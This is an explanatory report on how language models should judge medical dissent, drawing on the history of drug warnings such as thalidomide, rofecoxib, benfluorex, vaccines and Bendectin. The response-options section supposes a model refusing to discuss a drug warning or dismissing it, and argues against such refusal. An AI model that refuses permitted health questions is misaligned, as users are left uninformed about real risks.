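# How cautious language models should be about medical dissent, judged by the record of drug safety warnings

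## What a drug safety warning is, and what a language model must decide about it

A drug safety warning is a claim that a medicine may cause a particular harm. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issue many of these warnings. Others come first from patients, doctors or researchers, while regulators still consider the medicine acceptably safe. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, whether to believe warnings of both kinds. In this report, medical dissent means a claim about a treatment that contradicts what regulators or most specialists say at the time, whether or not it later proves true. Health misinformation is a narrower term for health claims that the best evidence available at the time shows to be false or misleading.

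Suppose a person with arthritis takes rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, and asks, "Is this painkiller bad for my heart?" In early 2001 nobody could answer with much confidence. The roughly 5,000 patients who took the drug before its approval in 1999 had shown no extra heart attacks or strokes, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). A later trial had found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on an older painkiller, naproxen, but the label did not include that result until April 2002.

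By April 2005 the same question had a much firmer answer. The maker had withdrawn the drug, and two senior FDA officials had reviewed the evidence on NSAIDs, the class of painkillers that includes both this drug and ibuprofen. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman (2005) concluded that the data best fitted a raised risk of serious heart events across the class. Short-term use, particularly at low doses, did not appear to raise the risk, so a good answer still depended on how much the person took and for how long.

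The drug was the same at both dates. In 2001, a model that answered "no" because the label had no such warning would have accurately repeated the official position but served the user badly, while answering "yes, certainly" would have gone beyond the evidence.

### Why trials before approval miss some harms

Drug companies design their clinical trials mainly to show that a drug works. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, point out that these trials are limited in size and length and leave out high-risk patients, and that investigators usually record side effects without specifying in advance which ones to look for. If a person with heart disease asks about a new drug, its trials may have excluded patients like them.

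The number of people who take a medicine before approval limits which side effects can be detected by then. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted these people for each of 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines (those for rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines.

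A trial programme of 1,787 people can miss a rare harm. If a harm strikes each person with probability p, the chance that all n people escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no cases among 1,787 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600. A harm that strikes 1 person in 10,000 would not appear in about 84% of trial programmes of that size. Ruling out such a harm with 95% to 99% confidence would take 30,000 to 50,000 patients without a single case, according to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*.

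The rule of three works for harms that hardly ever occur without the drug. Heart attacks are harder to link to a drug because some patients will have one anyway, so investigators have to compare two groups. If a drug doubles the risk of an event that strikes 1 person in 200 each year, the standard formula shows that a trial needs roughly 9,300 people for a full year, half of them on the drug, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

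Trials before approval can also miss harms that take a long time to appear. An international guideline from 1994, ICH E1, recommends that at least 1,000 people take a long-term medicine for a non-life-threatening disease before approval, with 300 followed for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 73% of the non-orphan medicines for chronic use met the one-year standard, but for some of the rest, the public documents gave no figure. A medicine that meets all these minimums can still carry a risk that emerges after 18 months, as rofecoxib's did in the trial that led to its withdrawal.

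The lack of a warning on a new drug's label is therefore decent evidence against common harms that appear quickly, but weak evidence against rare or slow ones. A model that treats both kinds alike will be overconfident that the drug has no rare or slow harms.

### From a report to a withdrawal

After approval, most suspicions about a drug start with an adverse event. FDA (2024) defines this as any untoward medical occurrence associated with a drug's use, whether or not the drug contributed to it. The agency reserves "adverse reaction" for events where there is some basis to believe the drug was the cause. A spontaneous report is a suspected case that a patient, clinician or company sends in unprompted. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, processed 1,322,748 of these reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

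Spontaneous reports are good for catching rare and unexpected events but very bad for measuring risk. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes why. Many events go unreported, others are reported several times, news coverage and lawsuits change how often people report, and the databases hold no reliable count of how many people took the drug. A user who tells a model that there are 4,000 reports of heart attacks with some medicine has said little about its danger unless they also say how many people took it and how many of them would have had a heart attack anyway.

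Regulators search the reports for drugs and events that appear together more often than expected. If 2% of all reports about one drug mention liver failure, against 0.5% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4, which is high enough for regulators to look more closely. But because the ratio is calculated only from reports, it doesn't directly measure how often patients taking the drug develop liver failure.

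A safety signal is information strong enough to justify checking a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an adverse event. A signal does not establish that the medicine caused the event. EMA's *Signal management* lists the patient's illness and other medicines as possible causes. In the EU process EMA describes, regulators then validate and confirm the signal, decide its priority, assess it and recommend what to do.

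Assessors have to look for other explanations at this stage, and some are easy to miss. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give an example from the COX-2 inhibitors, the drug class that includes rofecoxib. Patients prone to stomach bleeding are more likely to receive these drugs, which can make the drugs look like a cause of bleeding.

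In 2025 the EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. Twenty-six led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one went to a formal review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in the same period. National regulators supplied 27 of the 60 confirmed signals, so dividing 60 by 1,201 does not give the share of those potential signals that were confirmed.

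The FDA posts a quarterly list of potential signals, now drawn from AEMS, the database that replaced FAERS in March 2026. People often misread this list. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing means the agency is evaluating a signal, not that it has found the drug to have the risk, and that the agency is not suggesting patients stop taking the drug. The evaluation may lead to no action, a call for more data, a label change, a special programme to manage the risk, or the drug's suspension or withdrawal.

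The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) sets the standard for a warning on the label at reasonable evidence of a causal association, which is more than a signal but less than proof. A contraindication tells doctors not to use the drug in a given situation. When a contraindication is based on reactions already seen in patients, the agency ordinarily expects a well-established causal link. A boxed warning is the most prominent warning the FDA requires on a label. In a withdrawal, the maker or a regulator takes the medicine off the market.

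The order and speed of these steps vary from drug to drug. Singh and Loke cite a review of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, about two thirds of which relied on spontaneous reports, so the agency can take a severe measure without waiting for a new trial. Other measures take years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, so the other half came later. Safety actions came sooner for cancer drugs with accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years to the first action.

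A claim can stop being dissent partway along this path. Once a regulator lists a signal for liver failure, "this drug may cause liver failure, and the regulator is checking" describes the official position, but "this drug causes liver failure" still goes beyond it.

### Three kinds of dissent

The discussion so far concerns claims that an approved product does harm. People also bring models claims that a standard treatment does not work, or that a treatment specialists have rejected does. When a trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less, the result is called a medical reversal.

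Past drug scandals show that official assurances can fail, and advocates of rejected treatments often cite them to argue that regulators may be wrong about their cure too. But the scandals mostly show this for rare and slow harms, where the evidence at approval is thin for the reasons given above. A warning about an approved drug therefore often fills a known gap in the evidence. If investigators have already tested a rejected treatment properly, a claim that it works has to overturn trials that found no benefit.

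Anecdotes can also be better evidence that a drug causes harm than that a remedy works. If a handful of patients develop a very rare blood disease soon after starting a new drug, their cases can be strong evidence against it, because almost nobody gets that disease otherwise. Recoveries in a handful of patients who took an unapproved remedy are much weaker evidence, because people recover from most illnesses without it, and those who don't recover seldom write testimonials. There is also a nearly endless number of substances that someone could propose as a cure for any serious disease, and most of them will do nothing.

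The argument is weaker when a treatment was rejected for lack of trials rather than because it failed in them. Nobody has then shown the claim to be false, and a model should say so, although an untested remedy is still unlikely to work. The credibility of a claim that a standard treatment is useless also depends largely on whether anyone ran a good trial of the treatment before it became standard.

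### Calibration, and four ways an answer can turn out

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the claims prove true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 warnings a 20% chance of being right. If about 20 turn out to be right, the model was calibrated on that set. If 45 do, it was too dismissive, and if only 4 do, it was too credulous. A single case can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because a warning correctly given a 20% chance will still prove right one time in five.

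Testing a model on different kinds of medical dissent together can hide bad judgment. In an invented example, a model assigns a 20% chance of being true to each of 100 warnings about approved drugs and 100 claims for rejected treatments. If 38 of the warnings and 2 of the other claims prove true, the overall rate is 40 in 200, which matches the model's 20%. Yet the model gave the drug warnings about half the probability they deserved and the claims for rejected treatments ten times the probability they deserved. A test of calibration has to measure each kind separately.

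Sooner or later a probability has to become an answer, and for a safety warning there are four possible results.

| | The model takes the warning seriously | The model dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is true | The user learns of a real risk | Missed harm |
| The warning is false | False alarm, if the model endorses or spreads it | The user avoids a needless scare |

With the same evidence, a model that accepts warnings more readily will miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms. How readily it should accept them depends on the consequences of each error. Reducing both errors requires better evidence or better use of it. It can also take years to learn whether an answer was right, and Singh and Loke note that there is no universally accepted standard for telling a true risk from a false signal.

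### What a model can do with a claim

"Takes seriously" and "dismisses" are crude labels for what is really a range of responses. Faced with a warning, a model can:

- explain the claim, including who makes it and how far it has got with regulators, which requires no belief in it at all;
- weigh it, by saying how likely it is to be true and on what evidence;
- suggest that the user talk to whoever prescribed the drug;
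- advise the user to stop taking the drug;
- refuse to discuss it.

These call for very different levels of confidence. A 10% chance of serious harm may well justify a call to the doctor, but it may be far too low to justify advice to stop a drug that controls a dangerous condition. On the day rofecoxib left the market, the FDA still told patients to contact their physician to discuss stopping the drug and alternative treatments, and said the risk to any one patient was very small.

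A good answer to the person who asked in early 2001 could have described the trial that compared the drug with naproxen, said that the evidence was worrying but unsettled, and suggested talking to the prescriber, more urgently if the person already had heart disease. Refusing to answer is less safe than it looks. If the warning is true, the user is still taking the drug and is no better informed, just as after a dismissal. If the warning is false, the user has only whatever prompted the question to go on.

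## Warnings that proved right: thalidomide, rofecoxib and other withdrawals

People who distrust official assurances about medicines often cite thalidomide, with good reason. The case involved two separate warnings. Doctors spent about two years trying to establish that the drug damaged nerves. The warning about birth defects, the one most people remember, became public only days before the drug left the West German market.

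### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. Customers could buy it without a prescription. The company advertised it as non-toxic, largely because huge doses did not kill laboratory animals. Pregnant women took it for sleeplessness and nausea.

In October 1959 Ralf Voss, a neurologist in Düsseldorf, asked Grünenthal whether thalidomide could harm the peripheral nerves. The company replied that it knew of no such effect. Voss described cases to other German doctors during 1960. On 31 December that year, the British Medical Journal printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner. Florence had four patients with tingling that began in the feet and spread to the hands, and all four had taken thalidomide for at least 18 months. Three had stopped taking it two or three months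 earlier and had improved markedly, though not completely. Florence asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing.

The letter had its greatest effect at the FDA, where Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined in August 1960, was reviewing Richardson-Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States. By law at the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept objecting because the company's evidence on absorption and long-term toxicity was thin. She came across Florence's letter in February 1961. In May she told the company that it seemed to have known about the nerve damage without disclosing it, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company never supplied adequate evidence and withdrew the application in March 1962.

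Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves might also injure a fetus, and that nobody had shown otherwise, though she did not predict the birth defects. Delay would also do little harm, since Americans who couldn't sleep had other sedatives. The drug still reached some Americans despite her refusal. Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as investigational supplies, and the FDA eventually counted 17 affected births, some to mothers who had obtained the tablets abroad.

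In West Germany, neurologists published more cases in the spring of 1961. Grünenthal applied in May to make thalidomide prescription-only, and three states did so in August, but sales continued.

The first known child with thalidomide injuries was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug went on sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home. Over the next few years German paediatricians saw more and more babies with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1961 Hans-Rudolf Wiedemann in Kiel published a description of the increase but did not identify the cause.

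Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, questioned the mothers of malformed babies about everything they had taken. On 15 November 1961 he telephoned Grünenthal to say he suspected Contergan, its brand of thalidomide. Three days later he told a meeting of paediatricians in Düsseldorf that he suspected a drug, without naming it. At a meeting with state officials on 24 November, the company resisted withdrawing Contergan and offered instead to print a warning for pregnant women. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported the suspicion on 26 November, and by the next day Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug.

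William McBride, a Sydney obstetrician who much later lost his medical licence over scientific fraud, had independently come to suspect thalidomide too. In a letter printed in The Lancet on 16 December, he wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe ones. In January, Lenz reported in the same journal on 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug in early pregnancy, and said that other doctors had written to him about 115 more. The usual estimate is that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy, and nobody knows how many miscarriages it caused.

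A careful reader of the public evidence should have taken the warning about nerve damage seriously from 31 December 1960. It was based on only four patients, but they had the same unusual set of symptoms after the same long exposure, and they improved when they stopped the drug. The benefit of a sleeping pill was also small compared with the harm of lasting nerve injury.

Ordinary readers could first have learned of the birth defects on 26 November 1961. The malformations were so rare without the drug that a few dozen exposed mothers were strong evidence, and McBride's letter soon added a second source from another continent. At the start of 1961, a model could not have warned a pregnant woman about the birth defects, but it could have told her that the drug might damage nerves, that there was no good evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, and that she could do without it.

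### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2001

The argument over rofecoxib went on much longer, because heart attacks are common even among people who take no drug. Merck had designed rofecoxib to avoid the stomach and bowel complications caused by older NSAIDs. In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues cite an estimate that these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital each year and killed 16,500.

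Those older drugs block two related enzymes. COX-1 helps to maintain the stomach lining and makes platelets clump together, while COX-2 produces pain and swelling at inflamed sites. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve pain and spare the stomach. But COX-2 also helps to produce prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots. A drug that lowered prostacyclin without also reducing platelet clumping might make clots more likely. Researchers published evidence in 1999 that these drugs did lower prostacyclin, so a plausible mechanism for heart attacks was known before the trial that found them.

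That trial, VIGOR, enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose that the FDA had approved for long-term use, and half took naproxen. The median follow-up was nine months. The final counts, including three heart attacks that the published paper left out, were:

| Patients with an event | Rofecoxib (4,047 people) | Naproxen (4,029 people) |
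|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, bleed or other upper gut event | 56 | 121 |
| Complicated gut event, such as severe bleeding | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attack | 20 | 4 |
| Serious clot-related event, including heart attack | 45 | 20 |

The rofecoxib group had 21 fewer complicated gut events, the benefit Merck had designed the drug to provide, but 25 more patients with serious clot-related events. At this dose, the harm was about as large as the benefit.

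This was hard to see in the paper, which the New England Journal of Medicine published on 23 November 2000. Bombardier and colleagues gave the heart attacks only as percentages, 0.1% on naproxen and 0.4% on rofecoxib, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen. They also reported that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients whose history called for protective aspirin, which the trial did not allow. Among the other patients, the difference was not statistically significant.

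The three missing heart attacks all occurred in patients on rofecoxib whose history did not call for aspirin. At least two of the paper's authors knew of them about four and a half months before publication, according to Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) in *Expression of Concern*. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported Merck's reply that the three cases occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. A cut-off date can justify leaving cases out of a main analysis, but it does not explain why the paper did not mention them at all, when its authors had time to add a sentence.

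The FDA had the extra cases by August 2000. It made all 20 public in a review posted on 8 February 2001, according to a CMAJ timeline. An FDA advisory committee discussed the trial that month. Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021) describes Merck marketing the drug aggressively over the same twelve months and asking the FDA to approve it for rheumatoid arthritis as well.

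Merck proposed that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. This was reasonable, because naproxen suppresses platelet clumping about as strongly as low-dose aspirin, and the trial had no placebo group that could settle the question. But the size of the difference between the two drugs counted against it. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevented about 30% in the large prevention trials.

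Because chance could have exaggerated the difference, the published figures just about allowed for rofecoxib being harmless and naproxen preventing heart attacks, but the missing cases made that hard to accept. With 17 heart attacks against 4, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk starts at 1.39. At that lower limit, naproxen would have needed to prevent only 28% of heart attacks, which an aspirin-like drug might do. With the missing cases included, the count is 20 against 4 and the interval starts at 1.68, so naproxen would have needed to prevent at least 40%.

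In May 2001 Merck nevertheless issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". That September the FDA sent the company a warning letter that called the claim "simply incomprehensible" and accused Merck of playing down the heart attacks in its promotion. A person who relied on the label, which did not yet mention the finding, would not have known that the FDA objected so strongly.

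### The 2001 reanalysis

Three cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic published the best-known early warning between the press release and the warning letter. In *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) used the VIGOR data in the FDA's files to calculate a relative risk of 2.38 for serious clot-related events on rofecoxib compared with naproxen (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

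VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues used the placebo groups from four aspirin prevention trials, in which 0.52% of people had a heart attack each year. The rate was 0.74% on rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.80% on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 inhibitor, in a trial called CLASS. This comparison was the weakest part of the paper because, as the researchers acknowledged, rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack, so VIGOR's patients might have exceeded 0.52% on any treatment.

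They also reported evidence that didn't support their warning. CLASS found no significant difference in cardiovascular events between celecoxib and two older NSAIDs. Two six-week trials of rofecoxib at a quarter of the VIGOR dose had only 12 cardiovascular events between them, too few to show much either way. In the FDA's database of spontaneous reports, 99 cases of clotting involved rofecoxib and 102 involved celecoxib, which was no evidence that rofecoxib was more dangerous. But spontaneous reports depend on someone suspecting the drug, and doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old patient has a heart attack.

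The paper recommended only a trial designed to measure heart risk and, until then, caution in prescribing the drugs to people at risk of heart disease. Other specialists disagreed. Relias Media's *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, a commentary on the paper, concluded that the drugs' heart risk was probably no greater than that of most standard NSAIDs and that doctors did not need to change significantly how they used the drugs.

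The critics had a point about celecoxib, which is still on the market. In 2016 a trial of about 24,000 people found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen, although an earlier trial had found more heart attacks and strokes at higher doses. Mukherjee and colleagues were right about rofecoxib and right to call for a trial, but Merck's later withdrawal of rofecoxib is not a reason for a model to grade their whole paper as true.

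### When was the evidence strong enough?

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004 because of APPROVe, a trial that tested whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Its 2,587 patients took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that 3.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Naproxen could not explain that difference, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it.

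Five weeks later Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, argued that Merck should have acted years earlier. Their cumulative meta-analysis pooled the trials available at each date, recalculating the result as each new trial arrived. By the end of 2000 the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. The relative risk of heart attack was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), an estimate that barely changed with another year of data.

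That is strong evidence that something differed between the groups by the end of 2000, but weaker evidence about what it was. In the final data, the relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.93 in comparisons with naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and 1.04 against placebo. Jüni and colleagues correctly pointed out that chance could explain these differences, but with 64 heart attacks in total, their test had little power to detect a real one. A defender of rofecoxib could have taken the placebo result as vindication.

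The stronger argument against the naproxen theory came from 11 observational studies, which together suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result. But ten of the 11 appeared in 2002 or later, so nobody could have used this argument in 2000. The Merck-funded studies also found more protection from naproxen than the others did.

Researchers later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reports that the rate of clotting events or death was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo in the trials finished by December 2000, and 1.43 times as high by September 2004. So well before APPROVe, Merck had access to placebo comparisons that pointed to harm, but outside readers did not have all of them.

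The earliest date at which a careful reader should have taken the rofecoxib warning seriously is 23 November 2000. From that day a large, blinded, randomized trial was on record with more than four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib, and laboratory work had already suggested how the drug might cause them. The authors' preferred explanation needed naproxen to outperform aspirin by a wide margin. From 8 February 2001, when the FDA posted the full count, harm from rofecoxib was the likelier explanation. A flat statement that rofecoxib causes heart attacks would still have been premature, and in my judgment

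 it stayed premature until the naproxen studies began to appear in 2002.

When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Jüni and colleagues found no sign of such a delay, with a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months and 2.17 in longer ones. The APPROVe trial had few events in its early months, so it could easily have missed an early difference. Someone who had taken the drug for three months could not safely assume they had faced no extra risk.

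### How many people did rofecoxib harm?

The most quoted estimate of rofecoxib's harm comes from David Graham, an associate director in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety who had spent 20 years at the agency (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He told the Senate Finance Committee that the drug might have caused up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, and named five other drugs that worried him (HealthDay, 2004). In January 2005, he and his colleagues published a version of the estimate, 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

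Americans filled about 107 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6% of them at high doses. To estimate the extra heart attacks, Graham's team used a relative risk of 5 for high doses, from VIGOR, and 2 for standard doses, from APPROVe. Averaged over all prescriptions, the extra risk is 0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1, or about 1.5 times the background rate. They put the background rate at 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, which gives 12 to 19 extra cases per 1,000. At those rates, the published totals imply roughly 7.3 million person-years of use.

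The estimate of extra cases depends heavily on the relative risks used. Graham's team had also compared heart patients with matched controls among members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.23 times as high on standard doses of rofecoxib, and 3.00 times as high on high doses, as in people who had stopped taking NSAIDs. Putting those figures into the same formula gives about 31,000 to 50,000 extra cases. Both studies' figures are shaky, since only ten of the Kaiser heart patients were taking a high dose and the VIGOR figure of 5 rests on 24 heart attacks.

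FDA officials defended the agency's record at the hearing. One dismissed Graham's research as "junk science", according to *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. That was unfair, since within five months Jenkins and Seligman's review for the FDA had accepted a raised heart risk across the whole class of drugs. The number of people harmed is much less certain than the fact of harm. A model can fairly say "tens of thousands", but repeating "140,000" without the range and the assumptions overstates what is known.

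### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976. Servier marketed it for people with diabetes or high blood fats, and many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from the diet drug fenfluramine. Fenfluramine left the US market in September 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

A cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of valve disease in a benfluorex user in 1999, and Spanish doctors published another in 2003. The drug left the Spanish market that year but stayed on sale in France. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began collecting cases in 2007. Her team compared 27 patients whose mitral valve leaks were unexplained with 54 whose leaks had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, against three of the 54. French regulators suspended the drug in November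 2009.

The withdrawal came ten years after the Marseille report. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and withdrawal. Later estimates of the deaths in France ranged from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter, and fined the French medicines agency for its delay.

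A careful reader could have been suspicious from late 1997, before anyone had reported a case in France. The shared breakdown product made valve damage likely enough to justify heart scans to check for it. This evidence was much stronger than most arguments from mechanism, because the same substance had already harmed people.

### Three vaccine harms that surveillance found

Official monitoring systems did much to uncover three harms caused by vaccines, as outsiders had done for benfluorex. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus diarrhoea, in August 1998. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. Chance could easily have produced that difference. By July 1999 the US reporting system for vaccines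 had received 15 reports of intussusception, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. The maker withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants.

In August 2010, Swedish and Finnish authorities reported that some children and teenagers given Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic flu, had developed narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that causes sudden sleep. In September, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said the evidence did not yet establish a link. Finnish researchers then found that narcolepsy was almost 13 times as common in vaccinated 4- to 19-year-olds as in unvaccinated ones, a difference of about one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated. In July 2011, the EMA advised against the vaccine for people under 20 unless they had no alternative.

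The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. Several European countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 after reports of blood clots. On 14 March the company said it had found no increase in clots in the lungs or legs among 17 million vaccinated people. But doctors were worried about a different problem, a rare combination of clots, often in the veins of the brain, with a low platelet count. The EMA reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people, and on 7 April it listed the combination as a very rare side effect. Six days later US authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over six similar cases in nearly seven million doses.

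A user who asked in mid-March 2021 whether "the vaccine causes blood clots" therefore needed two answers. The evidence on ordinary clots was reassuring, but the evidence on the rare kind was worrying and changing weekly. A model that addressed only ordinary clots would have used accurate numbers to dismiss a true warning about the rare kind.

The harms were real, but they do not show that vaccines in general are unsafe. Each harm involved particular products, and the authorities could estimate roughly how rare it was. For an older adult facing a wave of COVID-19 in spring 2021, the disease posed a far greater risk than the clots did, so several countries reserved AstraZeneca's vaccine for older people and offered younger people a different one.

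### Rosiglitazone, a warning that stayed in dispute

Steven Nissen, who co-wrote the 2001 rofecoxib reanalysis, published another warning in May 2007. He and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the result barely reached statistical significance. In September 2010 the FDA tightly restricted the drug and the EMA recommended its suspension.

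RECORD, a large trial of rosiglitazone, had found no overall increase in hospital admissions or deaths from cardiovascular causes, but critics doubted its methods because patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Independent researchers at Duke University later re-examined the trial's records and also found no clear excess of heart attacks. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013, but European regulators did not bring the drug back. Rosiglitazone does raise the risk of heart failure, and the US label still carries a boxed warning about it.

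Sources disagree on whether the 2007 warning about rosiglitazone and heart attacks proved right. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) includes rosiglitazone among 95 drugs withdrawn over deaths, which would mean the critics were right, but the FDA later judged the heart-attack warning overstated. Anyone who tests a model on past warnings should either leave this one out or give credit for an answer near the middle. Patients in 2007 faced an easier decision than the scientific question, because a doctor could switch them to another diabetes drug without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

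## Warnings that proved wrong, and the harm they did

The worst false claims about medicines have probably killed as many people as the worst drugs. Some of the people who made these claims had good records. William McBride, who was right about thalidomide in 1961, later campaigned against another medicine for pregnant women and was wrong.

### Bendectin, 1969 to 2013

Bendectin, known to British and Australian doctors as Debendox, was a pill for morning sickness. When it went on sale in 1956, it contained doxylamine (an antihistamine), vitamin B6 and dicyclomine (which relaxes the gut). The manufacturer removed dicyclomine from the American version in 1976 because the FDA had concluded that it did not make the pill more effective.

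The first warning about Bendectin came from Canada in 1969, when a doctor named Patterson described a baby with limb deformities whose mother had taken the drug in the first month of pregnancy. Patterson described a second such baby in 1977, and British doctors reported more cases in 1978. Limb defects after a pill for nausea looked alarming to people who remembered thalidomide.

But the reported birth defects had less in common with one another than those caused by thalidomide. *Safety of Drug Therapy for Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* (Huff, 1980) recounts the Canadian Medical Association's reply to Patterson that some 130 reported cases worldwide showed no particular pattern of defects, and that doctors had prescribed Bendectin to more than 20 million women. *Bendectin* (Brent, 1995), a review of the evidence, calculates that 30 million pregnancies would produce about 10,000 babies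 with limb defects by chance alone. So few reports from a population that size are not evidence that the drug caused the defects.

By 1980, Bendectin had been examined in studies with comparison groups. In one, 628 children whose mothers had taken the drug were no more likely to have birth defects than 4,353 whose mothers had taken nothing for nausea. But a 1979 study had found that exposed babies had 1.8 times the odds of a heart defect. A careful reader in 1980 could therefore have ruled out a risk as large as thalidomide's, but not a small increase in one particular defect. A follow-up in 1985 put the figure for heart defects at 1.09 times the odds, a difference that chance could easily explain.

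McBride testified for families suing the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. Widukind Lenz, who had also been right about thalidomide, testified for the company.

The paper at the center of McBride's fraud, *Effects of Scopolamine Hydrobromide on the Development of the Chick and Rabbit* (McBride, Vardy and French, 1982), tested scopolamine, a travel-sickness drug that was never in Debendox. Accounts of the fraud often get this wrong. *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud* (Milliken, 1993) calls scopolamine a component of Debendox, and *Painting the mice* (Lawson, 2012) describes the paper as being about Debendox itself. Scopolamine does block some of the same nerve signals as dicyclomine, a Debendox ingredient, but the American version had not contained dicyclomine since 1976. Even as published, the rabbit result was weak. Two of the does that drank scopolamine had malformed fetuses, while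 eight that were injected with it had none.

Phil Vardy and Jill French, the junior scientists named as co-authors, found that the published figures did not match the laboratory's records. In his 1983 *Note on the Paper 'Effects of Scopolamine Hydrobromide'*, McBride conceded that the rabbits had swallowed less of the drug than stated, and blamed the water containers. An Australian radio programme made the accusations public in 1987. McBride later admitted to a medical tribunal that he had altered the dosage data, and in 1993 the tribunal upheld four of seven allegations about the research. He lost his licence that year and regained it in 1998. Brent also criticizes McBride's studies of Bendectin's actual ingredients, which gave animals very high doses, but the fraud finding concerned scopolamine.

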